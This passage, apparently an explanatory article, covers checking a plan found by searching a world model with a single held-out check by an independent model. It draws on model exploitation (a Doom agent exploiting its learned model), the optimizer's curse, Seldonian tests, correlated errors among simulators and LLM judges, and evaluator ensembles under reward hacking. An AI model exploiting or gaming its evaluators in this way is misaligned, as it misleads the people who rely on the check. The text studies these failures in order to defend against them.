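# Checking a plan once against a secret, independent model before accepting it

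## Why a plan found by searching a model needs a second check

A world model is a system that predicts how some part of the world will change, especially in response to actions. It may be a neural network trained on recordings, a set of physical equations, or a mixture. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by this function, not by architecture. Engineers and AI systems use world models to try actions out before taking them. A plan is a fixed course of action, or a fixed rule for choosing actions, that someone offers for acceptance. Searching for a plan means generating many candidates, running each through the model, and keeping the one with the best predicted outcome.

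Planners search in a fast learned model because the number of candidates can be large. In the robot tasks that Sommer and Schilling (2026) studied in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, the strongest conventional planner ran 9,000 simulated futures for every decision, which would be impossible with a real robot and often with a detailed simulator too. In *WingBench*, a benchmark for aircraft-wing design (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a learned model scores a wing in about a second, while the detailed airflow simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours on average.

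In this fictitious example, a chemical reactor runs a heat-releasing reaction in batches. A cooling plan sets how much coolant flows through the jacket around the vessel at each minute of the batch. Operating conditions vary with the temperature and purity of the feed and with the temperature of the cooling water, which depends on the weather. A plan is unsafe if the reactor overheats in at least 1% of operating conditions, and an unsafe plan is unacceptable whatever else it achieves. The search model is a simulator of the reactor, and the searcher is an optimization program that may query the simulator without limit.

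Suppose the search ends with a plan that overheats in 0.2% of simulated conditions, well under the limit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all simulators have errors, and searching for the best score also selects for plans that those errors make look better than they are.

### Model exploitation

Researchers call this model exploitation. The optimizer finds transitions that the model gets wrong and gets high predicted returns that do not carry over to the real environment. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned world models, describes this as the central vulnerability of training a policy inside such a model.

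Suppose the reactor simulator is right about 9,980 of 10,000 candidate cooling plans and far too optimistic about the other 20. A plan drawn at random has a 0.2% chance of being one of those 20, but the top-ranked plan is almost certainly one of them if the errors are large enough to lift them above the rest. The simulator can therefore be very accurate on average and still be wrong about the plan the search selects.

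*World Models* (2018) describes the best-known case. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that, in some runs, stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. It could also make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving, though neither tactic works in the real game.

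Ha and Schmidhuber also varied the model's temperature, which sets how random its predictions are. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. Agents trained there averaged 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 averaged by a policy of random moves. At 1.15, the agent averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game, so the noisier, harder model gave the agent less to exploit.

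The failure persists in the much larger and better models built since. In failed episodes of a robot arm that had to pick up a cube, Sommer and Schilling found that one of their world models predicted that the cube would "magically" attach to the arm after grasps that missed it. They point out that better search cannot fix this. Retraining the world model on the arm's own failures raised the share of achievable successes from 83.4% to 88.6% with that model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. They say that the repair reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

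### A definition, and how far it reaches

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University gave the term a formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Take two transition models, that is, two accounts of which state follows which action with what probability. Write J₁(A) for the total reward that plan A earns on average under the first, and J₂(A) for the same quantity under the second. The two models are exploitable if there are plans A and B with

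J₁(A) > J₁(B) and J₂(B) > J₂(A).

If two models rank plans A and B in opposite orders, and the second model matches reality, then choosing a plan by the first is a mistake.

The main result is that every pair of transition models is exploitable on a large set of plans, unless one model is trivial (it gives all the plans the same value) or the two are equivalent (they rank all the plans in the same order). A set is "large" if it contains at least one plan together with every sufficiently small variation of it. If some small change to a plan in the set improves it under one model and worsens it under the other, then the plans before and after the change are the pair A and B. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two models agree about every improvement, and the proof shows that they must then rank all the plans in the same order.

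Discarding the bad plans first does not help, because the result also applies to the set of all nearly optimal plans. It might not apply to a short finite list of plans, but the paper finds no simple condition that guarantees this.

This is a weaker statement than the title suggests. It says that an inverted pair exists. It does not say that the inversion is big, or that a search will land on it, and the paper itself grants that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety. It therefore offers a graded version, in which an inversion counts only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than a margin ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and two models whose next-step probabilities differ by at most δ (in total variation distance), no such inversion can occur up to an effective planning horizon of

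H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this comes to 11 steps. That is not long, even though a model with a one-percent error per step is good by most standards.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed little on a simulated swing-up task, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. A planner that fixes a cooling schedule in advance has to predict the whole batch and does not replan along the way.

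### Why the winner is overrated

A selected plan can disappoint even when the model is right on average about every candidate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options have exactly equal value and each is estimated with independent, unbiased, normally distributed noise, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces these numbers in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* and gives a proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, or it would not have been chosen, and its true value is at most as high. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

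Average disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, and it shrinks as those values move apart, though more slowly than first published. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

Suppose that the reactor simulator is perfect, and that the searcher tries 1,000 cooling plans, all of them unsafe because each overheats in 2% of conditions. The searcher runs each plan in 100 randomly drawn conditions. The probability that a given plan never overheats in those runs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 130 of the 1,000 plans will never overheat in the test. The search returns one of these plans, with an estimated overheating rate of zero.

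Nothing in that score gives the problem away. A plan that truly never overheats would also show 0 out of 100.

This is sampling error, which arises because the check used a finite number of random trials. More trials reduce it. The standard error of a 2% overheating rate is 1.4 percentage points with 100 conditions and 0.14 with 10,000. Testing only the winning plan on a fresh draw of conditions would also expose much of this error, since a plan with a true rate of 2% has an 87% chance of overheating at least once in 100 new conditions.

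The same effect occurs when someone uses real trials to choose. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a ten-hero battle game and chose among versions of it by playing the real game. The version that looked best won 45% of the 60 games used to compare versions, but only 34% of 300 games not used for any choice.

### The error that more trials do not shrink

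Suppose the simulator assumes that the walls of the cooling jacket are clean, but in the plant deposits build up on them and slow the flow of heat. Plan A starts cooling late and relies on removing a lot of heat quickly. It overheats in 0.2% of simulated conditions but 3% of real ones. Plan B starts cooling early and overheats in 0.5% of simulated conditions and 0.6% of real ones. Plan A therefore ranks above Plan B in the simulator, even though Plan B overheats less often in the plant and only Plan A exceeds the 1% threshold there.

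This is systematic error, which is built into the model and does not shrink with more trials in that model. Simulating ten million more batches would only give a more precise estimate of plan A's simulated overheating rate of 0.2%. Systematic error can do harm even if it doesn't favour one plan over another. If the simulator understated every plan's overheating rate by one percentage point, it would rank the plans correctly, but some unsafe plans would still appear safe.

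A model can fit past data closely and still lead to a plan with no real benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst fits a straight line to the results of randomly assigned treatments, and the line matches those data as closely as one likes. The treatment with the highest predicted benefit is the most extreme one, whose real benefit is zero. Splitting the data into separate samples does not prevent this, because the chosen treatment lies in a region where the line is much less accurate than it is on average.

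Kieto measured the same shift in the battle game, where destroying enemy towers brings reward. On its training data, the world model predicted about the right number of tower falls. On games played by the policy trained inside it, the model predicted 1.79 times the real number. When training continued without a safeguard, the policy went from winning about 30 of 60 real games to winning between zero and eight within four to six updates. Predicted reward, predicted deaths and the other measures taken inside the model correlated with real wins at no more than 0.37 in either direction, while kills counted in the real game correlated at 0.84. The evidence comes from one game in a single-author preprint, but it is a rather direct test, and the measures taken inside the model did not reveal that the search was exploiting it.

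One response is to mark down the winner's score. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version, which mixes each estimate with a prior expectation. This works if the prior and the error distribution are right, but Ben-Haim questions where those distributions would come from. For plan A, the engineers would need to know how wrong the simulator is about late cooling, and they do not. Repairing the model with real data is also worth doing, but when someone searches the repaired model, the search again selects the winner for its high score.

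### Search one model, then ask another once

The alternative is to get the evidence from a held-out checker, which is an independent model, a test set or a real trial that the searcher has never queried. The searcher queries the search model as much as it needs to, settles on one plan, and submits that plan to the checker once. The checker returns a pass or fail, which decides whether the plan is accepted.

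The second model can be a useful check even if it is no better than the first. Wang and colleagues note that a learned simulator may be good enough for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them, if a policy can exploit it. A second reactor simulator will also have faults, but nobody has searched 10,000 cooling plans for the one that benefits most from them. Plan A passes the check only if the second simulator is also wrong about late cooling, so the two simulators must not share their errors.

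Statisticians do a similar check with held-out data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) withholds the test outcomes from the optimizer, then uses them to estimate the finished policy's value, which is enough to keep the winner's curse from biasing the evaluation. WingBench comes closest in engineering design. At set points in the search, a method recommends one wing, and the benchmark grades it once with a detailed airflow simulation, without reporting the grade back. But the grader is not held out, because the method can also query the same simulation up to 32 times during the search. The standard optimizers that Yang and colleagues tested recommend the best wing the simulation has already scored for them, if there is one.

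## How a single held-out check is run and what one pass shows

A held-out check has five steps: separate the checker from the search, freeze the plan, submit it, receive one verdict, and then accept the plan or fall back on a safe default. Each step is simple, but skipping any one can make a pass nearly worthless.

### The procedure in order

Before the search starts, the engineers in the reactor example have to set aside whatever the checker will use, which may be a second simulator, a list of operating conditions or the records of past batches. Anyone who tunes the search model must not see this material either, since the checker's results would otherwise reach the search through the tuned model. If the engineers skip this step, the search will favour plans that happen to survive the checker's own conditions, just as it favours plans that score well by luck in the search model, and the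 searcher can submit one of them knowing that it will pass.

A pass covers only the plan that the checker tested, so the searcher freezes every setting before the check. If an engineer later delays the coolant by two minutes to save water, the plant is running an untested plan. The searcher can store a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The engineers must also fix the pass rule in advance, including the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. Someone who can add trials after a bad result, or dismiss a failure as a sensor fault, can get almost any plan through.

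The searcher submits only one plan, because submitting ten and keeping whichever passes would turn the check into another round of search. The checker returns only a pass or a fail. If it also listed the conditions in which the reactor overheated, the searcher could patch the plan for those conditions alone.

If the check rejects a plan, the engineers need a safe default to use instead. For the reactor, this could be the cooling plan that the plant already uses, or not running the batch. The engineers need to choose the default before the check, because an operator with no acceptable alternative will be tempted to overrule the verdict. Sometimes no default exists. A batch that is already reacting needs some cooling plan, and having none is the worst option.

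### Seldonian algorithms

Machine learning has a full implementation of this procedure. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), defined a class of algorithms that they call Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user of such an algorithm says what counts as undesirable behaviour and how often the algorithm may return a solution that shows it. The algorithm must then satisfy

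Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is all the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the solution it returns, such as a trained predictor or a cooling plan. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a value above zero means too much of it. For the reactor, g would be the overheating rate minus 1%. The user chooses δ, often 0.05.

The probability comes from the randomness of the data. A particular cooling plan is either safe or unsafe, so it makes no sense to call it 95% safe. The constraint means that if someone collected many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unsafe solution. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that the constraint is probabilistic because, in general, nobody can guarantee that a learning algorithm will never behave undesirably.

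The simplest Seldonian algorithms split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂. Candidate selection uses D₁ to pick a single solution, and a safety test then uses D₂ to decide whether to return it. If the test fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the user can go back to whatever was in use before. Thomas and colleagues concede that the approach may not be viable where some new decision has to be made.

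The safety test computes m separate estimates of g from D₂, one per data point in the simplest case. In one common version, the candidate passes if

mean + t · s / √m ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates and t is the 95th percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom (for δ = 0.05). The left side is an upper bound on g that holds with roughly 95% probability. A candidate that looks safe on average will still fail if the estimates are too few or too scattered.

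UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial for programmers, explains that the guarantee holds however the algorithm finds its candidate, as long as the search does not use D₂. A bad search leads to more rejections, but the limit on the chance of returning an unsafe solution does not change. Thomas and colleagues show that without the split, if an algorithm chooses among all the solutions that pass a 5% test on the same data, its chance of returning an unsafe one can be as high as 5% times the number of possible solutions, up to 100%.

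Candidate selection would waste most of its submissions if it ignored the coming test, since the solution with the best score is often unsafe. It therefore predicts the verdict from its own data. It looks for the best-scoring solution that satisfies

mean₁ + 2 · t · s₁ / √m ≤ 0,

where the mean and the standard deviation now come from D₁, but m is still the number of estimates in the safety test. The algorithm knows the rule of the test and how much data the test will use, and nothing about what those data contain. The factor of 2 is there because the search tends to fit D₁ too closely and becomes overconfident. The tutorial calls this factor a hack.

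How much data to hold back is also a matter of judgment. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data for the search and 80% for the test. The example code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% for the search and 60% for the test, and the accompanying text says that this split is arbitrary and that the best split is an open question. The code's test returns a single true or false, as a held-out checker should.

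### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to use scores from nine entrance exams to predict each student's average grade (0 to 4) over three semesters. They defined undesirable behaviour as a gap of more than 0.05 between the average prediction errors for women and for men, and set δ to 0.05.

Linear regression without the constraint produced a gap of −0.28, and a neural network and a random forest each produced −0.27. All three predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. Three variants of the Seldonian algorithm produced gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

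This shows that the constraint can be met on real data with little loss of accuracy. It is weak evidence for the 5% limit, though, because the researchers predicted each student's grade after training on all the other students, so any two training sets were almost identical. A second experiment on the same records, predicting whether a student's average would be above 3.0, is a better test. Thomas and colleagues drew 250 random training sets at each of several sizes and tried five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian classifiers broke the chosen fairness limit in fewer than 5% of runs at every size and under every definition. Two competing methods designed for fairness often broke it when the training sets were small.

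The check can require a lot of data. In a simulated hiring problem, the version with the t-test needed around 10,000 data points before it returned a solution more than half the time. A stricter version, which replaces the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality, needed around 300,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound for any distribution of results within a known range, whereas the t-test assumes that the average of the estimates is normally distributed.

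That assumption can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose a cooling plan overheats in 2% of conditions and the checker runs it in ten. There is an 82% chance that it never overheats in those ten runs. If it never does, all ten results are identical, so their standard deviation is zero, the t-test puts the upper bound on the overheating rate at 0%, and the plan passes. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this mistake, but it needs 14,979 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%.

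### Why 299 trials

For a test that can only succeed or fail, direct counting gives a valid answer with far fewer trials. Suppose a plan overheats in a share p of operating conditions, and the checker draws n conditions at random. The probability that the plan survives all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want a plan with an overheating rate of 1% or more to have at most a 5% chance of surviving, so they need

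0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

The smallest number of trials that works is 299. A plan that overheats in exactly 1% of conditions passes 298 trials with probability 0.0500 (just above the limit) and 299 trials with probability 0.0495. Plans with higher overheating rates are less likely to pass. If the reactor plan passes 299 independent random trials without overheating, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its overheating rate is below 1%.

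Showing that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, that is 2,995 trials, and for 0.01% it is 29,956.

The figure of 299 depends on several assumptions. The test conditions must be independent draws from the same distribution that the plan will meet in use. If the engineers test 299 batches in one cold week, the cooling water is cold in all of them, and the result is weak evidence of how the plan will perform in August. The plan must not depend on the draws, so the searcher freezes the plan first and never sees the draws. The checker must also recognise every overheating.

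The 1% also refers to overheating in the checker, which is the same as overheating in the plant only if the checker is right. Plan A really overheats 3% of the time, so it would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing 299 real trials. If the second simulator shared the first one's mistake about the cooling jacket, and so also put the rate at 0.2%, plan A would have a 55% chance of passing. The 299 trials don't show whether two simulators are likely to share such a mistake.

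### What the 95% does not mean

A pass does not mean that the plan has a 95% chance of being safe, even if the checker is perfect.

Suppose a searcher produces 1,000 plans, and the engineers test each on its own fresh set of 299 conditions. Of these, 900 overheat in 1% of conditions and are unsafe, and 100 overheat in 0.2% and are safe. About 45 of the unsafe plans and 55 of the safe ones pass, so nearly half of the accepted plans are unsafe, although each unsafe plan had only a 5% chance of passing. The Seldonian constraint has the same limitation, because a run that ends in "No Solution Found" counts as safe.

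How strongly a pass indicates that a plan is safe therefore depends on how often the searcher submits unsafe plans. A search that exploits its model may submit unsafe plans most of the time. In this example, if only one submitted plan in ten were unsafe, about 1% of the accepted plans would be unsafe.

The test also often rejects good plans. Plan B overheats in 0.6% of real conditions, which is within the limit, but it would pass all 299 real trials only 17% of the time. The engineers can allow one failure in 473 trials and still keep the false pass rate at 5%. This raises plan B's chance of passing to only 22%, and that of a plan with a 0.2% rate from 55% to 76%. A searcher who knows the rule does better to aim well below the limit, as candidate selection does, because a plan that overheats in 0.02% of conditions passes the original test 94% of the time.

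### Held-out data

Existing records are usually the easiest checker to obtain, but the search cannot use the records held out for the check. In the regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, that meant holding out 80% of the data.

Held-out records work best when what is being tested doesn't change the outcome. Predicting a student's grade doesn't change the grade, so one set of records can be used to score any number of predictors. But a new cooling plan changes the temperature in the reactor, and the records show only what happened under the old plans. Statisticians can partly correct for this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded outcomes that the new plan would have made more likely. Thomas and colleagues used it in a simulated experiment on insulin doses for diabetes, though they held no data back. They had to assume that every choice possible under the new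 treatment was also possible under the earlier one. If no past batch started cooling as late as plan A does, reweighting the records can't show what plan A would do.

### A second simulator

A simulator can run plans that nobody has ever tried. Robotics researchers already use one simulator to check policies trained in another, which they call sim-to-sim validation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *E2E-Fly* for quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. They train a flight policy in VisFly, a simulator that can render up to 6,000 images a second, and then run it unmodified in AirSim, a separate simulator with detailed physics and realistic images. They do this to test whether the policy copes with different dynamics and whether it relies on quirks of VisFly, before a failure could crash a real drone.

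Most of the work here is engineering. Sun and colleagues had to build an interface between the two simulators and adapt their drone-control software so that one policy could run in both. The reactor engineers would have more work to do if they had to write a second simulator from scratch, although running 299 batches in it might then take an afternoon.

After AirSim, the policy goes through hardware-in-the-loop testing. A real quadrotor flies in an empty space while cameras track its position and a computer sends the policy images of virtual obstacles. The motors and airflow are real, but hitting a virtual obstacle does no damage. The policy flies among real obstacles only after this stage.

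Sun and colleagues report that policies for six tasks, including landing and racing through gates, worked on real drones without further tuning. This is good evidence that the whole process can produce working policies, but it doesn't show how well AirSim catches bad ones, because they do not report how many policies failed in AirSim or how many passed and later failed in flight. The process is also a development tool, meant partly to speed up debugging, and a developer who retrains a policy each time it fails in AirSim is using AirSim as part of the search for a policy.

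### A real trial

Of the three, only a real trial avoids simulator error between the test and the plant, as long as the test conditions are representative. But it is slow, and at one batch a day, 299 batches would take almost ten months.

Failure is affordable for a drone. The two quadrotors Sun and colleagues built cost about $630 and $280. The cheaper one keeps its main computer on the ground, where a crash cannot break it, and the control software returns the drone to a stable hover when it detects a hazard.

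A real trial on the reactor reveals an unsafe plan only by letting the reactor overheat, so a test that catches an unsafe plan at least 95% of the time also has at least a 95% chance of overheating the reactor when the plan is unsafe. Stopping at the first failure limits the damage to one overheating but doesn't prevent that one. The risk is no lower when failures are rarer, because the test then needs more trials to catch an unsafe plan as reliably. Real trials are therefore too dangerous to use as the check when a single failure would cause the harm the check is meant to prevent.

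Sometimes the engineers can make failures harmless. They could install an emergency system that floods the reactor with coolant well before the temperature becomes dangerous, and count every activation as a failure. The trial is then only as safe as the emergency system. Testing in a small pilot vessel would also limit the damage, but a small vessel has more wall area per litre and loses heat more easily, so it is really another model of the plant.

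Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and severe episodes can triple a person's risk of dying within five years. For their diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of human metabolism. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved it as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing, before treatments for type 1 diabetes are tried in people. Thomas and colleagues describe the simulator as imperfect and warn against using their learned doses directly on patients.

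## Whether the second model makes the same mistakes as the first

A checker can be accurate on average and still be a poor check. The unsafe plans it receives are ones the search model has wrongly accepted, so the checker should be judged by its false-pass rate on those plans. If it tends to be wrong about the same plans as the search model, this rate can be many times its false-pass rate on unsafe plans in general.

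### What correlation does to the check

Suppose there are 10,000 unsafe cooling plans for the reactor, and the search model and the checker would each wrongly pass 5% of them, or 500, if it tested all 10,000. If the two models' errors are independent, the checker passes 5% of the 500 plans that got through the search, or 25.

Now suppose that the errors have a correlation of 0.4. A correlation of 0 means that a mistake by one model makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that both models pass exactly the same unsafe plans. If each model wrongly passes a share p of all unsafe plans, and their mistakes have correlation r, then the share of unsafe plans from the search that the checker also passes is

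p + r(1 − p).

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.4, this is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.43. The checker now passes 215 of the 500 plans instead of 25, although its average accuracy is unchanged.

Even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the false-pass rate, to 9.75%. Correlation also limits how much a better checker helps. If the checker passed only 1% of all unsafe plans, but the correlation were still 0.4, it would pass about 18% of the unsafe plans that got through the search.

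In the reactor example, the correlation could arise because both simulators assume a clean cooling jacket.

Harder search can make this worse. The more candidates the searcher tries, the larger the error in the winner's favour tends to be. If the checker's errors are correlated with the search model's, the checker will tend to overrate the winner too. The table shows how often the checker passes the winner if every candidate is equally unsafe, both models' errors follow a normal distribution, and the checker passes 5% of unsafe plans drawn at random. (The 0.4 here is the correlation between the sizes of the errors, which is not quite the same quantity as the correlation between wrong verdicts.)

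| Candidates searched | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | about 14% |
| 1,000 | 5% | about 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | about 63% |

If the two models' errors are independent, a searcher that tries a million plans is no more likely to get an unsafe one past the checker than a searcher that tries one. This is the main advantage of a held-out checker, and it disappears once the errors are correlated.

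Searching harder doesn't always raise the false-pass rate. The search model's largest errors may come from a fault the checker doesn't share, such as a time step too long to capture a sudden rise in temperature. The top plans will then score well because of that fault, and a checker with a shorter time step will reject them.

### Two simulators and a camera

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two smart-home simulators with a real home. Fixed plans switched smart lights on or off and checked the result after a set delay, sometimes as short as 0.05 seconds. All 240 trials passed in the first simulator, SimuHome. In the real home, a camera recorded 42 trials in which the light had not yet changed when the plan checked it. These failures occurred when lights were being switched off, at delays of up to 0.25 seconds. Once the lights had settled, all 240 trials had succeeded.

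Zhan and colleagues chose lights because a light that goes out slightly late harms nobody. They are more concerned about something like a space heater on a smart plug, where a program might act as if the heater were already off.

They then replayed 160 of the trials in a second simulator, S5-HES, which a different team had built. S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not check what a camera would see after 0.05 seconds. That left 120 trials in which both simulators could check the visible effect. All 120 passed in both simulators, including 21 that had failed in the real home.

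Used as a held-out checker, the second simulator would therefore have wrongly passed all 21 of these trials. Requiring a pass from both simulators did lower the share of accepted trials that failed, from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because S5-HES gave no verdict in the other 40 trials. Zhan and colleagues attribute the missed failures to simulators representing success as a fixed property of the final state, when in a real home it is a process that takes time.

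The overlap of 120 trials is small, and the trials repeated a limited set of commands, delays and devices in one home, so the 21 failures are closer to a few failures observed several times each. They are good evidence that these two simulators share this blind spot, but they don't show how often two simulators share one in general. The shared error appeared even though nobody had searched for plans that would exploit the first simulator.

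### Programs by 27 programmers

Teams that build models without communicating might produce models with different faults. Software engineers developed N-version programming in the same hope. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in a million.

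*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs make the same mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had strong reason to trust.

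Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the study's conclusion that a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

The programmers could make the same mistakes without communicating because some parts of the problem were hard for almost everybody. In a questionnaire, they gave "surprisingly similar" answers about which parts had caused them the most trouble. The experiment covered only one problem, and professional teams might do better, since most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. Still, two teams building reactor simulators could easily make the same mistake. Deposits on the cooling jacket are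 awkward to model, so the teams might each leave them out.

N-version programming was expensive because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap. Shared errors were also a problem, though, and language models seem rather prone to them.

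### Language models as judges

AI developers often use one language model, or several that vote, to judge another model's output. This gives researchers plenty of data on shared errors, because they can put the same questions to many models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

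Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Replacing a checker with a more accurate model lowers the average error rate, but it might also make the checker's errors more correlated with the first model's, which would reduce the benefit.

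Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because a wrong answer that both models gave counted as right, which is the same kind of error as a false pass.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors were in a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, almost the same as in the reactor example. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. By the same formula as before, when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 59% of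 the time.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. For k judges with average correlation r, this is

k / [1 + (k − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

Nine judges with these errors give about as much information as two independent ones. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94% for the panel.

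Agreement among the nine judges was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between them. It averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs were all between families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.456.

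Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answers are scored against a majority opinion. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Using both models in the search

An engineer with two simulators may be tempted to search against both, because a plan that has to score well in each can't win by exploiting a fault in only one.

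Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trained several neural networks to predict how simulated bodies move, then trained a policy on their predictions, choosing a network at random for each step. After every five updates, they compared the new policy with the old one in each network. Soon after the share of networks showing an improvement fell below 70%, they stopped training the policy, collected new data from the environment, and started again. They had found that checking progress in a single network was not enough, because that network "tends to make consistent mistakes".

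The method trained more stably than its rivals and needed far less data, but it had two weaknesses as an independent check. All the networks learned from the same data and differed only in their starting values and the order in which they received the data, so they could easily make the same mistakes where data were missing. The policy also trained against all of them, so none was held out to check it. New data from the environment, rather than the networks themselves, could expose an error common to every network.

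Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove how much protection a group of judges can give in this arrangement. A searcher generates K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score from J judges. Let v be the variance of the judges' average error from one candidate to the next. The winner's score then exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

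b + √(2v ln K),

where b is any error that affects all the candidates equally. The proof is short. The winner's overstatement, apart from b, can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution (Afrin and Shihab assume this), the largest of K errors averages at most √(2v ln K).

Correlation enters through v. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between judges is ρ, then

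v = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

As J grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero, but the second grows towards ρ. If ρ = 0.4, b = 0 and the searcher tries 1,000 candidates, the limit on the overstatement is 3.7σ with one judge and 3.1σ with two, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 2.35σ. With a million candidates, that minimum rises to 3.3σ.

These are upper limits, so the actual overstatement may be much smaller. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to a searcher that chooses each new candidate based on earlier scores, but only if the errors remain as well-behaved after every step as they were at the start. A searcher that learns to exploit the judges would break that condition.

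In a test on 120 school-level mathematics problems, with up to 32 candidate answers each, using five judges instead of one reduced the overstatement. But it raised the share of correct answers selected by only 2.8 percentage points, though the model producing the answers was weak and solved just 3% of the problems to begin with.

Adding the second simulator to the reactor search would therefore probably improve the plans somewhat. But the engineers would then have no held-out simulator to check the plans, and would need a third model or a real trial.

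### When the checker becomes the search model

Protein design has gone through this change. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein and can serve as a drug or a laboratory tool. Earlier methods for designing binders relied largely on Rosetta, software that scores candidates with physics-based energy formulas. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that their laboratory success rates were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets.

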